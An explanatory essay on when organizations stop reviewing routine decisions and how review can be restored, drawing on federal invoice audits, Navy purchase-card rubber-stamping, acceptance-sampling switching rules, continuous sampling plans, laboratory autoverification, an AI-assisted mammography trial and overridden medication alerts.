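# How organizations decide which routine decisions to stop reviewing, and whether they can start again

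## What review does, and how it comes to an end

A reviewer examines a decision or a piece of work, before it takes effect or soon after, and has the power to stop or change it. A manager approves an invoice, a programmer reads a colleague's change to a codebase, and the user of an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing files, over many steps) allows or refuses the agent's next command. Organizations use review to catch errors and sometimes to deter them. Review takes staff time and slows work, so most organizations eventually stop reviewing decisions that have become routine.

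Review can end by formal removal, when an organization decides on record that a class of decisions no longer needs it. This leaves a dated decision, with reasons, that someone can reopen. Review can also end by quiet lapse, without anyone deciding to end it, when reviewers keep signing as the procedure requires but no longer examine what they sign. This is usually called rubber-stamping, and the files look the same as they did when review worked.

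### Two ways to stop checking bills

Bill payment in the US government offers an example of each. Federal agencies must generally examine a bill before they pay it, and in the 1980s the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, ruled on requests for exceptions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, was auditing every utility invoice after payment and wanted to audit fewer. In 1987 GAO rejected GSA's first plan, under which no one would have checked invoices below GSA's own estimate. GSA had not calculated the savings or arranged to track the results.

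Two years later, GAO accepted a revised plan in *General Services Administration's Modified Proposal for Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices* (1989). GSA would audit every invoice that differed from its estimate by more than 15 percent, and a random 3 percent of the rest each month. The monthly check is a sample audit, a close examination of a random share of decisions that otherwise go unreviewed. The plan also had reinstatement triggers, conditions set in advance that bring review back. One wrong bill in the sample would lead to an audit of the past twelve months' bills on that account. GSA would return a vendor with a pattern of abuse to full verification, and could go back to auditing every invoice if sampling did not save money.

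At two Navy units in San Diego, staff bought goods with government purchase cards, and an approving official had to certify the monthly bills. GAO's *Purchase Cards* (2001) reports that all seven approving officials said they never looked at the supporting documents before certifying. Nobody had planned for them to skip this check. One official, who called the process largely a "rubber stamp", was responsible for more than 700 cardholder statements a month and had five days to certify them. That left three or four minutes per statement, even for someone with no other duties.

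Overload is only part of the explanation, because the other six officials had far fewer statements, an average of 55 a month, and did not check them either. They also pointed to a 1999 memorandum from the Navy Comptroller's office, under which they were to presume that charges were proper unless the cardholder objected in writing. The memorandum had formally weakened the check, which makes this a slightly less clear example of review lapsing without a decision, but no one had decided that bills needed no certification. The law still required it, and GAO judged the memorandum inconsistent with a certifying officer's duties. GAO thought the weak controls had contributed to five cases of alleged fraud at Navy units in the area, which totaled more than $660,000. For the following fiscal year, GAO again found Navy approving officials passing bills unreviewed, with too little time and training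 for the job.

### When review pays

The case for dropping review is usually a matter of cost. Reviewing an item pays when

error rate × catch rate × harm per error > cost of the review

where the catch rate is the share of bad items that reviewers stop. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a simpler version in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). As Michel Baudin's blog (2017) explains it, the manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the fraction of defective pieces is below that ratio, inspection does not pay; above it, the manufacturer should inspect every piece. Deming's ratio has no catch rate in it, which amounts to assuming that inspectors find every defect.

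At a hypothetical firm, 0.5 percent of items contain an error, reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, each missed error does $400 of harm, and each review costs $2. Reviewing an item prevents an average of $1.20 of harm (0.005 × 0.6 × $400), which is 80 cents less than the review costs, so the firm stops reviewing. Review would break even at an error rate of about 0.83 percent ($2 / (0.6 × $400)).

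Suppose errors later rise to 2 percent. Review would now return $4.80 an item, but the firm no longer does it. At 10,000 items a month, dropping review used to save the firm $8,000 a month and now costs it $28,000. If errors are at 2 percent for more than about 22 percent of the time, the firm would have done better to keep reviewing. The decision to drop review was correct on the figures available, but whether it stays correct depends on how soon somebody notices that the figures have changed.

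Deming's rule came with a safeguard that offices often lack. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the conditions: the factory tests the final product before it leaves, a bad part makes that test fail, and the fraction defective comes from a control chart, which is a running record of defects in incoming parts. A firm that stops reading invoices may have no later test, and no chart either, because it learned its error rate through review.

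The formula also treats the error rate as fixed, but review may help keep it low. Cardholders who know that no one reads the receipts have less reason to be careful or honest. An average harm of $400 can also hide a few very large losses. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) describes federal rules that limited this risk by letting agencies examine a statistical sample, rather than every voucher, only for vouchers of up to $2,500.

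### Telling a good system from an inattentive reviewer

Many organizations watch the approval rate, the share of reviewed items that reviewers let through. It is a poor guide, because a very high rate can mean either that the system makes few errors or that the reviewer has stopped reading. In the example above, an attentive reviewer approves 99.7 percent of items, while a reviewer who looks at nothing approves 100 percent. Over 200 items, the attentive reviewer is more likely than not to approve every one. The high approval figures for AI agents' permission prompts are ambiguous in the same way.

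A sample audit avoids this problem by counting the errors that got through. Even a sample with no errors puts a likely upper limit on the error rate. By the rule of three, if n randomly chosen items contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. If a share p of all items is bad, the chance that n random items are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

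Sample size matters more than the percentage sampled. If GSA had paid 1,000 bills in a month, its 3 percent sample would have held 30 bills, and finding no errors would have shown only that the error rate was below 10 percent, twice the 5 percent that GSA had assumed in its plan. If it had paid 10,000, the sample would have held 300, and finding no errors would have shown that the rate was below 1 percent. The illustrative firm needs about 360 items without an error to show that it is under its break-even rate. But even if its true error rate were 0.5 percent, a sample of that size would be free of errors only about one time in six, so in practice the firm would need a larger sample that allows for a few errors. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor catches only 60 percent of them, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to 5/n.

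Audits of this kind can cost much less than the firm saves by dropping review. If a close look costs $10 and covers 3 percent of items, it adds 30 cents to the average item, compared with savings of 80 cents. At 10,000 items a month, the auditor would expect to find one or two errors in normal times and about six after the error rate rises to 2 percent.

An organization can measure a reviewer directly by planting known errors among the items under review and counting how many the reviewer catches. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how many countries require this at airports. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, and tells screeners who spot one that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.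 The score covers only the kinds of threat that are planted.

### Why attention fades

Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, even if they keep trying. In a 2005 study, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and misses rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Detection can fall even more sharply for things that almost never appear. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 percent of the items that turned up more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that turned up less than 0.15 percent of the time.

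Haste may explain part of this. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. But forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and filming them raised detection overall without closing the gap between rare and common targets. Planting targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of the ordinary trials. Mixing in 50 extra trials with feedback raised the share of real targets that the students found, and false alarms stayed rare. When there were two kinds of target, however, detection improved mainly for the kind that the experimenters planted more often. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

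All these tasks are visual searches, so applying the results to a clerk checking invoices is an inference, although trained radiologists and airport officers do show the effect. If the inference holds, it changes the cost rule, because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If the firm's reviewers went from catching 60 percent of errors to catching 40 percent, review would return 80 cents an item instead of $1.20, and the argument for dropping it would be stronger.

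When the work under review comes from a machine, reviewers are also prone to automation complacency, which means they check a system less because it has usually been right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Most reviewers in offices and hospitals have other tasks.

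The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that supervising automated systems in process plants and on flight decks was close to impossible. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. Operators must also judge whether the computer is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do.

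Skill declines more slowly. Operators who no longer run the process become less skilled at it, and they lose track of its current state, which manual operators used to learn by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The most successful automated systems, those that rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore need the largest investment in training. Researchers have since looked for such losses in doctors and pilots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to people who supervise AI agents, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which users stop attending to what they approve. It is a position paper that relies on earlier research and users' own accounts, and it does not measure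 how fast the decline happens.

### The right to overrule and the ability to use it

Economists have reached rubber-stamping by a route that involves no fatigue at all. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes one. The superior also investigates, and with probability E learns enough to choose for herself. Otherwise she learns nothing. She may still refuse the proposal, but anything she picked blind would probably be worse, so she ratifies it. Her expected payoff is

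E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Here B is what she gains from the project she likes best, e is the probability that the subordinate is well informed, α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favorite, and g(E) is the burden of her own effort. She does best by investigating until the added burden of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B. That amount shrinks as the subordinate becomes more capable or the two sides' interests come closer together. A superior with good subordinates sensibly checks less, and so does one with too many subordinates, because overload makes further effort more burdensome. Urgency has the same effect. For example, thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it.

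On this account, some rubber-stamping is reasonable and even has an advantage, because subordinates put more work into proposals that are unlikely to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole claim this advantage only for the search for good projects. Where everyone knows beforehand what the wrong act is, as with embezzlement, they expect closer checking to improve behavior. Purchase cards mostly fall into this second category. They also consider the case where a subordinate acts without approval and the superior can reverse the action afterward, but reversing it does some harm of its own. She then steps in only when leaving the action in place would do more harm than reversing it, so her right to reverse an action is worth less the harder the action is to undo.

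Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, hold that a boss inside a firm can always overturn a subordinate's decision. In their view, delegation is a promise not to interfere that lasts as long as both sides gain from keeping it. If they are right, no firm permanently gives up its power to review. The Navy's officials had that power throughout.

### What must survive if review is to return

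Since the right to review is so durable, whether review can come back depends on having a rule or switch that restores it and a person entitled to use it. GSA wrote its triggers for restoring review into the plan. Without such triggers, restoring review means persuading the people who have been spared it. At the larger of the two Navy units, internal reviews in fiscal 2000 found problems with about 42 percent of the cardholder statements examined, but management blocked the corrections because cardholders and their supervisors complained about the paperwork.

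An organization still needs information about errors after routine review ends. Complaints and losses provide some of it, but late and unevenly. GSA's monthly sample was a steadier source, and the agency planned to keep each vendor's errors on file for five years so that it could spot patterns.

Review still requires enough skilled people with time to do it. GAO reported that, after an audit of its own card program, the Air Force adopted a policy to keep the number of accounts under each approving official reasonable.

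Finally, the workflow has to tolerate the delay that review causes. GSA checked bills after paying them and could deduct any overcharge from the utility's next bill, so an audit held nothing up. The Navy officials had five days to review the charges, however many there were. Restoring review there meant reducing the number of charges as well as adding reviewers. According to Government Executive's *Poor oversight, lax attitudes fuel Navy purchase card fraud* (2002), the smaller San Diego unit, which had six approving officials, added 41 more and cut the number of employees with cards from 292 to 173.

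## Written rules for checking less in factories and medical testing

The sampling plan that GSA adopted for its utility bills resembles rules that factories and military buyers have used for decades to decide how much of a delivery to inspect. Those rules specify how many good deliveries a supplier must make before the buyer inspects less, how many bad ones it takes before the buyer inspects more again, and when the buyer should stop relying on samples altogether. Hospital laboratories also have written rules for releasing test results that no one has looked at, and a large Swedish trial used software to decide which mammograms still needed two readers.

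### Accepting a lot on the strength of a sample

In acceptance sampling, a supplier delivers goods in lots, which are batches made under similar conditions. An inspector examines a random sample from each lot and counts the defective items. If the count is no higher than a set acceptance number, the whole lot passes, including the items nobody examined. Otherwise the lot fails, and the supplier may have to sort, rework or scrap it.

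The best-known rules began as an American military standard, MIL-STD-105. The 1963 version, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, was mandatory for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a civilian counterpart, ISO 2859-1. Both standards can be used to check data, records and administrative procedures as well as goods.

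The buyer first chooses an acceptance quality limit, or AQL. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) defines this as the worst tolerable average quality over a continuing series of lots. The AQL and the lot size then determine the sample size and the acceptance number. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a guide to the company's business software, gives an example with an AQL of 0.65 percent. The inspector draws 125 items and accepts the lot if no more than two are defective.

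A single sample of this kind is a weak test. A supplier with 0.65 percent defective goods has its lots accepted about 95 percent of the time, as intended, but a supplier with 2 percent defective goods, three times the limit, still has its lots accepted about 54 percent of the time. Results from several lots distinguish the two suppliers much better. The chance that at least two of the next five lots fail is about 75 percent for the worse supplier and about 2 percent for the better one. ISO therefore applies the AQL only where the buyer also follows rules for changing the level of inspection. A buyer who used the sampling tables without those rules would accept about half of the worse supplier's lots indefinitely.

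### How a supplier earns lighter inspection and loses it

Inspection usually starts at a level called normal. Under tightened inspection, a lot must meet a stricter criterion to pass. Under reduced inspection, the inspector takes a smaller sample, which makes it harder to tell good lots from bad. The table gives the switching rules in the final version of the military standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), and in ISO's 1999 edition as IFS describes it.

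| Change | Department of Defense, 1989 | ISO's 1999 rules, from IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row accepted, few enough defects in their samples, steady production, and a judgment that reduced inspection is desirable | A switching score of at least 30, steady production, and approval by the responsible authority |
| Reduced to normal | One lot rejected or borderline, irregular production, or another good reason | One lot not accepted, irregular production, or another good reason |
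| Normal to tightened | Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive lots | The same |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row accepted | The same |
| Tightened to stopped | Five rejections in total while on tightened inspection | The same |
| Stopped to tightened | Corrective action by the supplier | Better quality, and approval by the responsible authority |

Under the military rules, passing ten lots in a row is not enough for reduced inspection if the passes are too narrow. The defects found in all ten samples must also total no more than a limit in the standard's tables. ISO's switching score also guards against narrow passes. In the 125-item example, a lot adds three points if it would also have passed at the next stricter AQL, so ten such lots in a row bring the score to the required 30. A lot that would not have passed at that level resets the score to zero, even if the buyer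 accepts it. Where the acceptance number is zero or one, each accepted lot adds two points, so the supplier needs 15 lots.

One or two bad lots are enough to increase inspection without anyone's consent, but reducing it requires a long record of good results and someone's approval. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition, describes the move to tightened inspection as "automatic protection" for the consumer and lighter inspection as an incentive that the responsible authority may offer. An inspector who finds a second bad lot therefore does not have to persuade anyone that the supplier has become worse. The Navy's internal reviewers had to make a similar argument, and they lost it to cardholders and their supervisors.

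Under ISO's definition, the responsible authority can be the buyer, an outside certification body or the supplier's own quality department, and a written agreement can divide its duties among them. A supplier's quality department is not independent, because its own company saves money when it approves reduced inspection. The American rules also shifted control toward the supplier. In 1963 the Department of Defense allowed reduced inspection only if the responsible authority considered it desirable. The 1989 version kept the condition but no longer specified who decided whether it was met. It left inspection to the contractor's written procedures, which government representatives could ask to see.

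The rule for stopping also changed between the two versions. In 1963, sampling was supposed to stop if ten lots in a row remained on tightened inspection. Since 1989, the limit has been five rejected lots. A supplier that fails every lot now reaches the limit after five lots instead of ten. A supplier that fails only the fourth and eighth of ten lots never passes the five in a row needed to leave tightened inspection, so the old rule would have stopped sampling after the tenth lot. The new rule allows sampling to continue because only two lots were rejected. Under both rules, once a supplier reaches the limit, the buyer stops relying on samples until the supplier has dealt with the cause.

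Food inspectors use much the same rules. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans* applies them to visible defects in fruit. The US rules for inspecting food containers on the production line, which FindLaw reproduces, set a longer qualifying period for reduced inspection. A producer needs 40 consecutive portions of production with no more than one rejection, and the agency's administrator must consider reduced inspection desirable. A producer that qualifies can stay on normal inspection if the administrator approves.

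The standards also describe cases where sampling is unsuitable. If a defect could make a product dangerous, the responsible authority can require inspection of every item. The Department of Defense warned that its sampling plans do not suit processes with defect rates in the parts per million, because the samples are too small to measure such low rates.

Reduced inspection still takes a sample from every lot, while skip-lot inspection leaves some lots unexamined. ISO's 2026 edition brings skip-lot inspection into the main standard. In the earlier version that IFS describes, a supplier qualifies by having at least ten lots in a row accepted and earning 50 points within 20 lots. One bad lot interrupts the skipping, and the supplier then has six lots in which to qualify again. If it succeeds, inspectors resume skipping lots, but less often than before. If it fails, they go back to sampling every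 lot. The 2026 edition also includes methods for choosing at random which lots to skip, so that a supplier cannot predict which lots will go unchecked and put its worst work in them.

### Dodge's plan for a moving production line

On a production line, items arrive one at a time, and a factory may not want to wait for a complete lot before judging them. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for this situation, now known as CSP-1. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its two steps:

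1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen without bias. At the first defect, go back to step 1.

Suppose that a share p of items is defective and a share q = 1 − p is good. Step 1 is a series of attempts to reach i good items in a row. An attempt lasts (1 − qⁱ)/p items on average and succeeds with probability qⁱ, so the inspectors need 1/qⁱ attempts on average. The expected number of items in step 1 is therefore

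u = (1 − qⁱ) / (p·qⁱ)

In step 2, the chance that any given item is both in the sample and defective is f·p. The expected number of items that go by before the inspectors find a defect is

v = 1 / (f·p)

Inspectors examine all of the u items and a fraction f of the v items, so the average fraction inspected is

F = (u + f·v) / (u + v)

The next table shows this calculation for i = 100 and f = 0.1. The last column applies if inspectors replace every defective item they find with a good one.

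| Defect rate | Items in step 1 (u) | Items in step 2 (v) | Share of items inspected | Defects in goods leaving the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 10,000 | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 173 | 1,000 | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 327 | 500 | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 3,358 | 200 | 95% | 0.25% |

In the long run, at most about 1.1 percent of the goods customers receive are defective, whatever the defect rate in production. Customers receive fewer defective goods when the process is at its worst than when it is mediocre, because inspectors then examine almost everything.

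That protection depends on having enough inspectors. When the defect rate rises from 1 to 5 percent, the factory needs about four times as much inspection for the same output. If it had enough people to check only 30 percent of items and kept the line running, 3.5 percent of the goods it shipped would be defective instead of 0.25 percent. The fewer problems a factory has had in recent years, the more likely its managers are to have moved the inspectors to other work.

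ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), which preserves an old military standard for plans of this type, allows a factory to use them only if it has ample space, equipment and staff at or near the inspection point to inspect every item rapidly. If the inspectors are not ready when a defect turns up, the factory must hold back the flow of product until they are. A shortage of inspectors then reduces the factory's output, which managers will notice at once, while the customer remains protected.

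The fraction f also determines how much damage occurs before anyone reacts. If each defective item has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, an average of nine defects escape for each one that sends the inspectors back to step 1. This average is the same whether defects are common or rare. At the $400 of harm per defect assumed earlier for the hypothetical firm, losses average $3,600 before each return to full inspection. Inspecting one item in five would cut the average from nine escaped defects to four.

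Going back to full inspection after a single defect is disruptive, and Hryniewicz considers this the plan's weakest point. In 1951, Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, offered an alternative called CSP-2, in which inspectors keep sampling after one defect and return to full inspection only if they find another within a set number of items. This gives managers time to assemble a crew after the first defect. CSP-2 protects less well against a sudden drop in quality, so a further version, CSP-3, requires inspectors to examine the next four items immediately after a defect. ASTM does not permit CSP-2 for defects that could endanger people.

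Dodge's calculation assumes a stable process. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the defects reaching customers without that assumption, but with i = 100 and f = 0.1 the limit is about 8.2 percent instead of 1.1 percent. A process would reach that higher limit if it produced 100 perfect items whenever inspectors were checking everything, and only defects once they began sampling. Hryniewicz cites a description of this as the work of an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. A real supplier could do this to a lesser degree by taking more care while inspectors are checking every item. Under the ASTM rules, a customer can require changes if a supplier's own earlier checks make the goods look better during full inspection than they will later.

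ASTM's rules also require inspectors to return to checking every item after production has stopped for more than three operating days, or after a strike, a retooling or a significant change in materials, even if no defect has been found. After such an interruption or change, the process may differ from the one whose record justified sampling. That record was modest evidence to begin with, since by the rule of three, a run of 100 good items shows only that the defect rate was probably below 3 percent.

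The formulas also assume that inspectors recognize every defect they examine. Suppose they catch only 60 percent, as at the hypothetical firm, and the true defect rate is 5 percent. They then observe a rate of 3 percent. Each defect they miss goes to a customer and also counts as a good item toward the run of 100 that ends full inspection. They therefore complete that run sooner, and inspect 70 percent of the output instead of 95 percent. About 2.9 percent of the goods leaving the factory are then defective, more than ten times the share under perfect inspection.

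When a crew is inspecting every item, ASTM's remedy is to have another inspector re-examine a sample of what the crew has passed. If that inspector finds a defect, the crew restarts its count, and the supplier must tell the customer and improve the crew's work. After a second such defect, the customer may stop accepting the product. The customer may also do this if full inspection continues beyond a set number of items, so the supplier cannot rely on inspection indefinitely instead of repairing the process.

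### Laboratory results that no one looks at

In a hospital laboratory, a technologist traditionally reviewed each test result before releasing it to the doctor. With autoverification, software checks results against written rules and releases those that pass. The technologist reviews only the rest.

A range check holds a result that falls outside set limits. A delta check compares a result with the same patient's last one and holds it if the change is implausibly large, which can reveal a mislabeled tube. Other rules hold results when the analyzer reports a fault or the sample appears damaged. Some check for impossible combinations, such as more albumin than total protein, since albumin is one of the proteins in blood.

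Factory inspectors examine a random sample, whereas laboratory software checks every result and people examine only those that look unusual. If someone switches two healthy patients' tubes, both sets of results may look normal and be released. Staff could find some of these errors by comparing a random sample of released results with the original tubes and orders. Laboratories also run control samples with known values through their analyzers, much as airports plant pictures of weapons among luggage images. These controls show whether the analyzer is measuring correctly, but they give little evidence of whether a tube belongs to the patient named on it.

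The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes guidelines for medical laboratories, published *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* in 2006. It describes a general method that each laboratory can use to design and test rules for its own patients. A second guideline, from 2019, gives advice for particular branches of laboratory medicine.

To be accredited under the 2022 edition of ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, a laboratory must validate and approve its rules for automatic release before using them, review them regularly, and verify them again after any system change that might affect how they work. It must also be able to suspend automatic release quickly. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories in the United States, likewise expects the laboratory director to approve autoverification and staff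 to have a procedure for suspending it quickly. A laboratory that follows these rules has a recorded decision to stop reviewing some results and a tested way to reverse that decision, both of which the Navy's purchasing units lacked.

In *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (2014), Krasowski and colleagues described how their laboratory went from releasing 40 percent of results automatically to 99.5 percent over 13 years. By the end, even many dangerously abnormal results were released without a technologist's review. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2019) reported that a system for blood-clotting tests released about 79 percent of results automatically. The two figures come from different tests and different rules, so they do not show a trend. They also do not measure accuracy, because a laboratory can raise its release rate by loosening its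 limits.

The amount of work that would come back if a laboratory suspended autoverification depends on the share of results it releases automatically. At 99.5 percent, technologists review one result in 200, so a full suspension would give them 200 times as many to review. At 79 percent, they would have about five times as many. Suspending autoverification for only one test or one analyzer would be far more manageable, and many faults would require no more than that. The accreditation rules ensure that a laboratory can switch automatic release off, but not that it has enough technologists to take over.

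### One reader or two for a mammogram

In many European screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could select which mammograms needed both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

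Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The rate of false positives was almost the same in both. Because the AI group's radiologists could see the software's marks as well as its scores, the trial's results don't separate the benefit of those marks from the effect of dropping the second reader. A clinic that used only the scores might not get the same results.

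Finding more cancers did not settle whether fewer readings were safe, since some of the extra cancers might have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. A better measure of what screening missed is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. In the final results, published in *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000).

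The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This met the trial's standard of ruling out an increase of 20 percent or more, but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both.

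This is unusually strong evidence for dropping a review, because the investigators ran the old and new procedures side by side and counted errors from diagnoses made later, outside the screening process. The result also bears on the problem of rare targets. The software sent the riskiest examinations to two readers, so cancer was even rarer than usual in the examinations left to single readers. That might have made them more likely to miss it, but any such effect was not large enough to make the AI group worse off overall.

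The trial assigned women, not radiologists, to the two groups and measured one round of screening. It therefore cannot show whether radiologists who work with the software for ten years stay as good at finding cancers that it scores as low risk, or how well new radiologists learn if they seldom read alongside a colleague. It also cannot show whether a screening program that had cut its reading staff to match the lower workload could return to double reading if an update made the software worse.

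## Medication alerts that doctors override and hospitals switch off

Like the software in the Swedish mammography trial, hospital prescribing systems pick out cases for a second look, but here the doctor who wrote the order does the reviewing. The software compares each order with a drug database and the patient's record, and shows an alert if the dose is unusually high or the drug may interact with another one the patient takes. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by confirming the order.

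A medication alert helps the patient only if the doctor reconsiders the order. Hospitals formally end this review when they switch an alert off. It also lapses without a formal decision when doctors dismiss alerts unread, and it can lapse when a software fault stops an alert from appearing.

### What override rates leave out

In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), van der Sijs recalls introducing a prescribing system at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. Doctors complained that it produced too many useless alerts, and admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, reprinted in the book, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Serious overdose warnings were an exception, and doctors at one hospital overrode only 27 percent of them.

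Override rates have stayed high since. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that staff at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reported a 92 percent override rate for interaction alerts at one hospital.

An override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. A doctor may have good reason to override an alert, for example because the patient has taken the same drug combination before without trouble, or the record lists an allergy the patient does not have. In two of the studies van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, 36.5 and 39 percent of alerts were false alarms. Expert reviewers in one study agreed with 95.6 percent of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert, but doctors in the other overrode 48 percent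 of the correct warnings about doses for patients with kidney problems.

Harm after an override is uncommon. Three studies in the review found adverse events after 2.3, 2.5 and 6 percent of overridden alerts. Two studies judged whether the override had led to a preventable event. One found that it had in 0.8 percent of overrides, and the other found no such events. Even a rate of 0.8 percent means one preventable event for every 125 overrides, and doctors at a large hospital can override thousands of alerts a month.

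Doctors in intensive care can override many useful warnings even when most of their overrides are appropriate. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, they override about 90 percent of interaction alerts, and about 84 percent of those overrides appear appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, doctors therefore act on 10, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. If all 10 of the accepted alerts deserved action, doctors acted on 10 of the about 24 that did, or about 41 percent.

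Screening out trivial alerts helps, but doctors still override some alerts they should follow. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices that had screened out such alerts, doctors accepted 40 percent of drug interaction alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 32 percent of them inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The share of inappropriate overrides might be lower among prescribers who override less often.

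These figures don't show whether the doctor read the alert. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) surveyed doctors and dentists at Gunma University Hospital in Japan, and 55 percent of the 150 who answered said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. Only a quarter of those invited took part, so the true share could be quite different.

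### Too many alerts, or too long an exposure

Alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that needed no action, has at least two possible explanations. Doctors may receive more alerts than they can sort through, in which case a hospital should send fewer. Or they may gradually learn to disregard an alert they see repeatedly, in which case the hospital might do better to replace old alerts or change how they look.

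*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centers in and around New York. Most of the alerts were reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

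Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of the six new reminders that the researchers could follow. If familiarity alone wore down attention, the other five should have shown the same pattern. The reminder that declined was for flu vaccination in people over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

These results support the overload explanation, although the overload came from the number and repetition of alerts, not the number of patients. If a clinician accepts 20 percent of reminders when there are three per visit, that is 0.6 reminders a visit. With a fourth reminder, the 30 percent drop lowers acceptance to 14 percent, or 0.56 a visit. The clinician accepts about as many reminders as before, so the extra one mostly displaces others. Clinicians who had time for only a fixed amount of preventive care per visit would show the same pattern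 without becoming less attentive.

The data are also consistent with clinicians learning to ignore a particular alert for a particular patient. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once for a patient overrode 99.9 percent of its repeats for that patient that year. This may be sensible, since a repeat seldom contains new information, but it makes them unlikely to respond if the patient's condition changes and the same alert becomes important.

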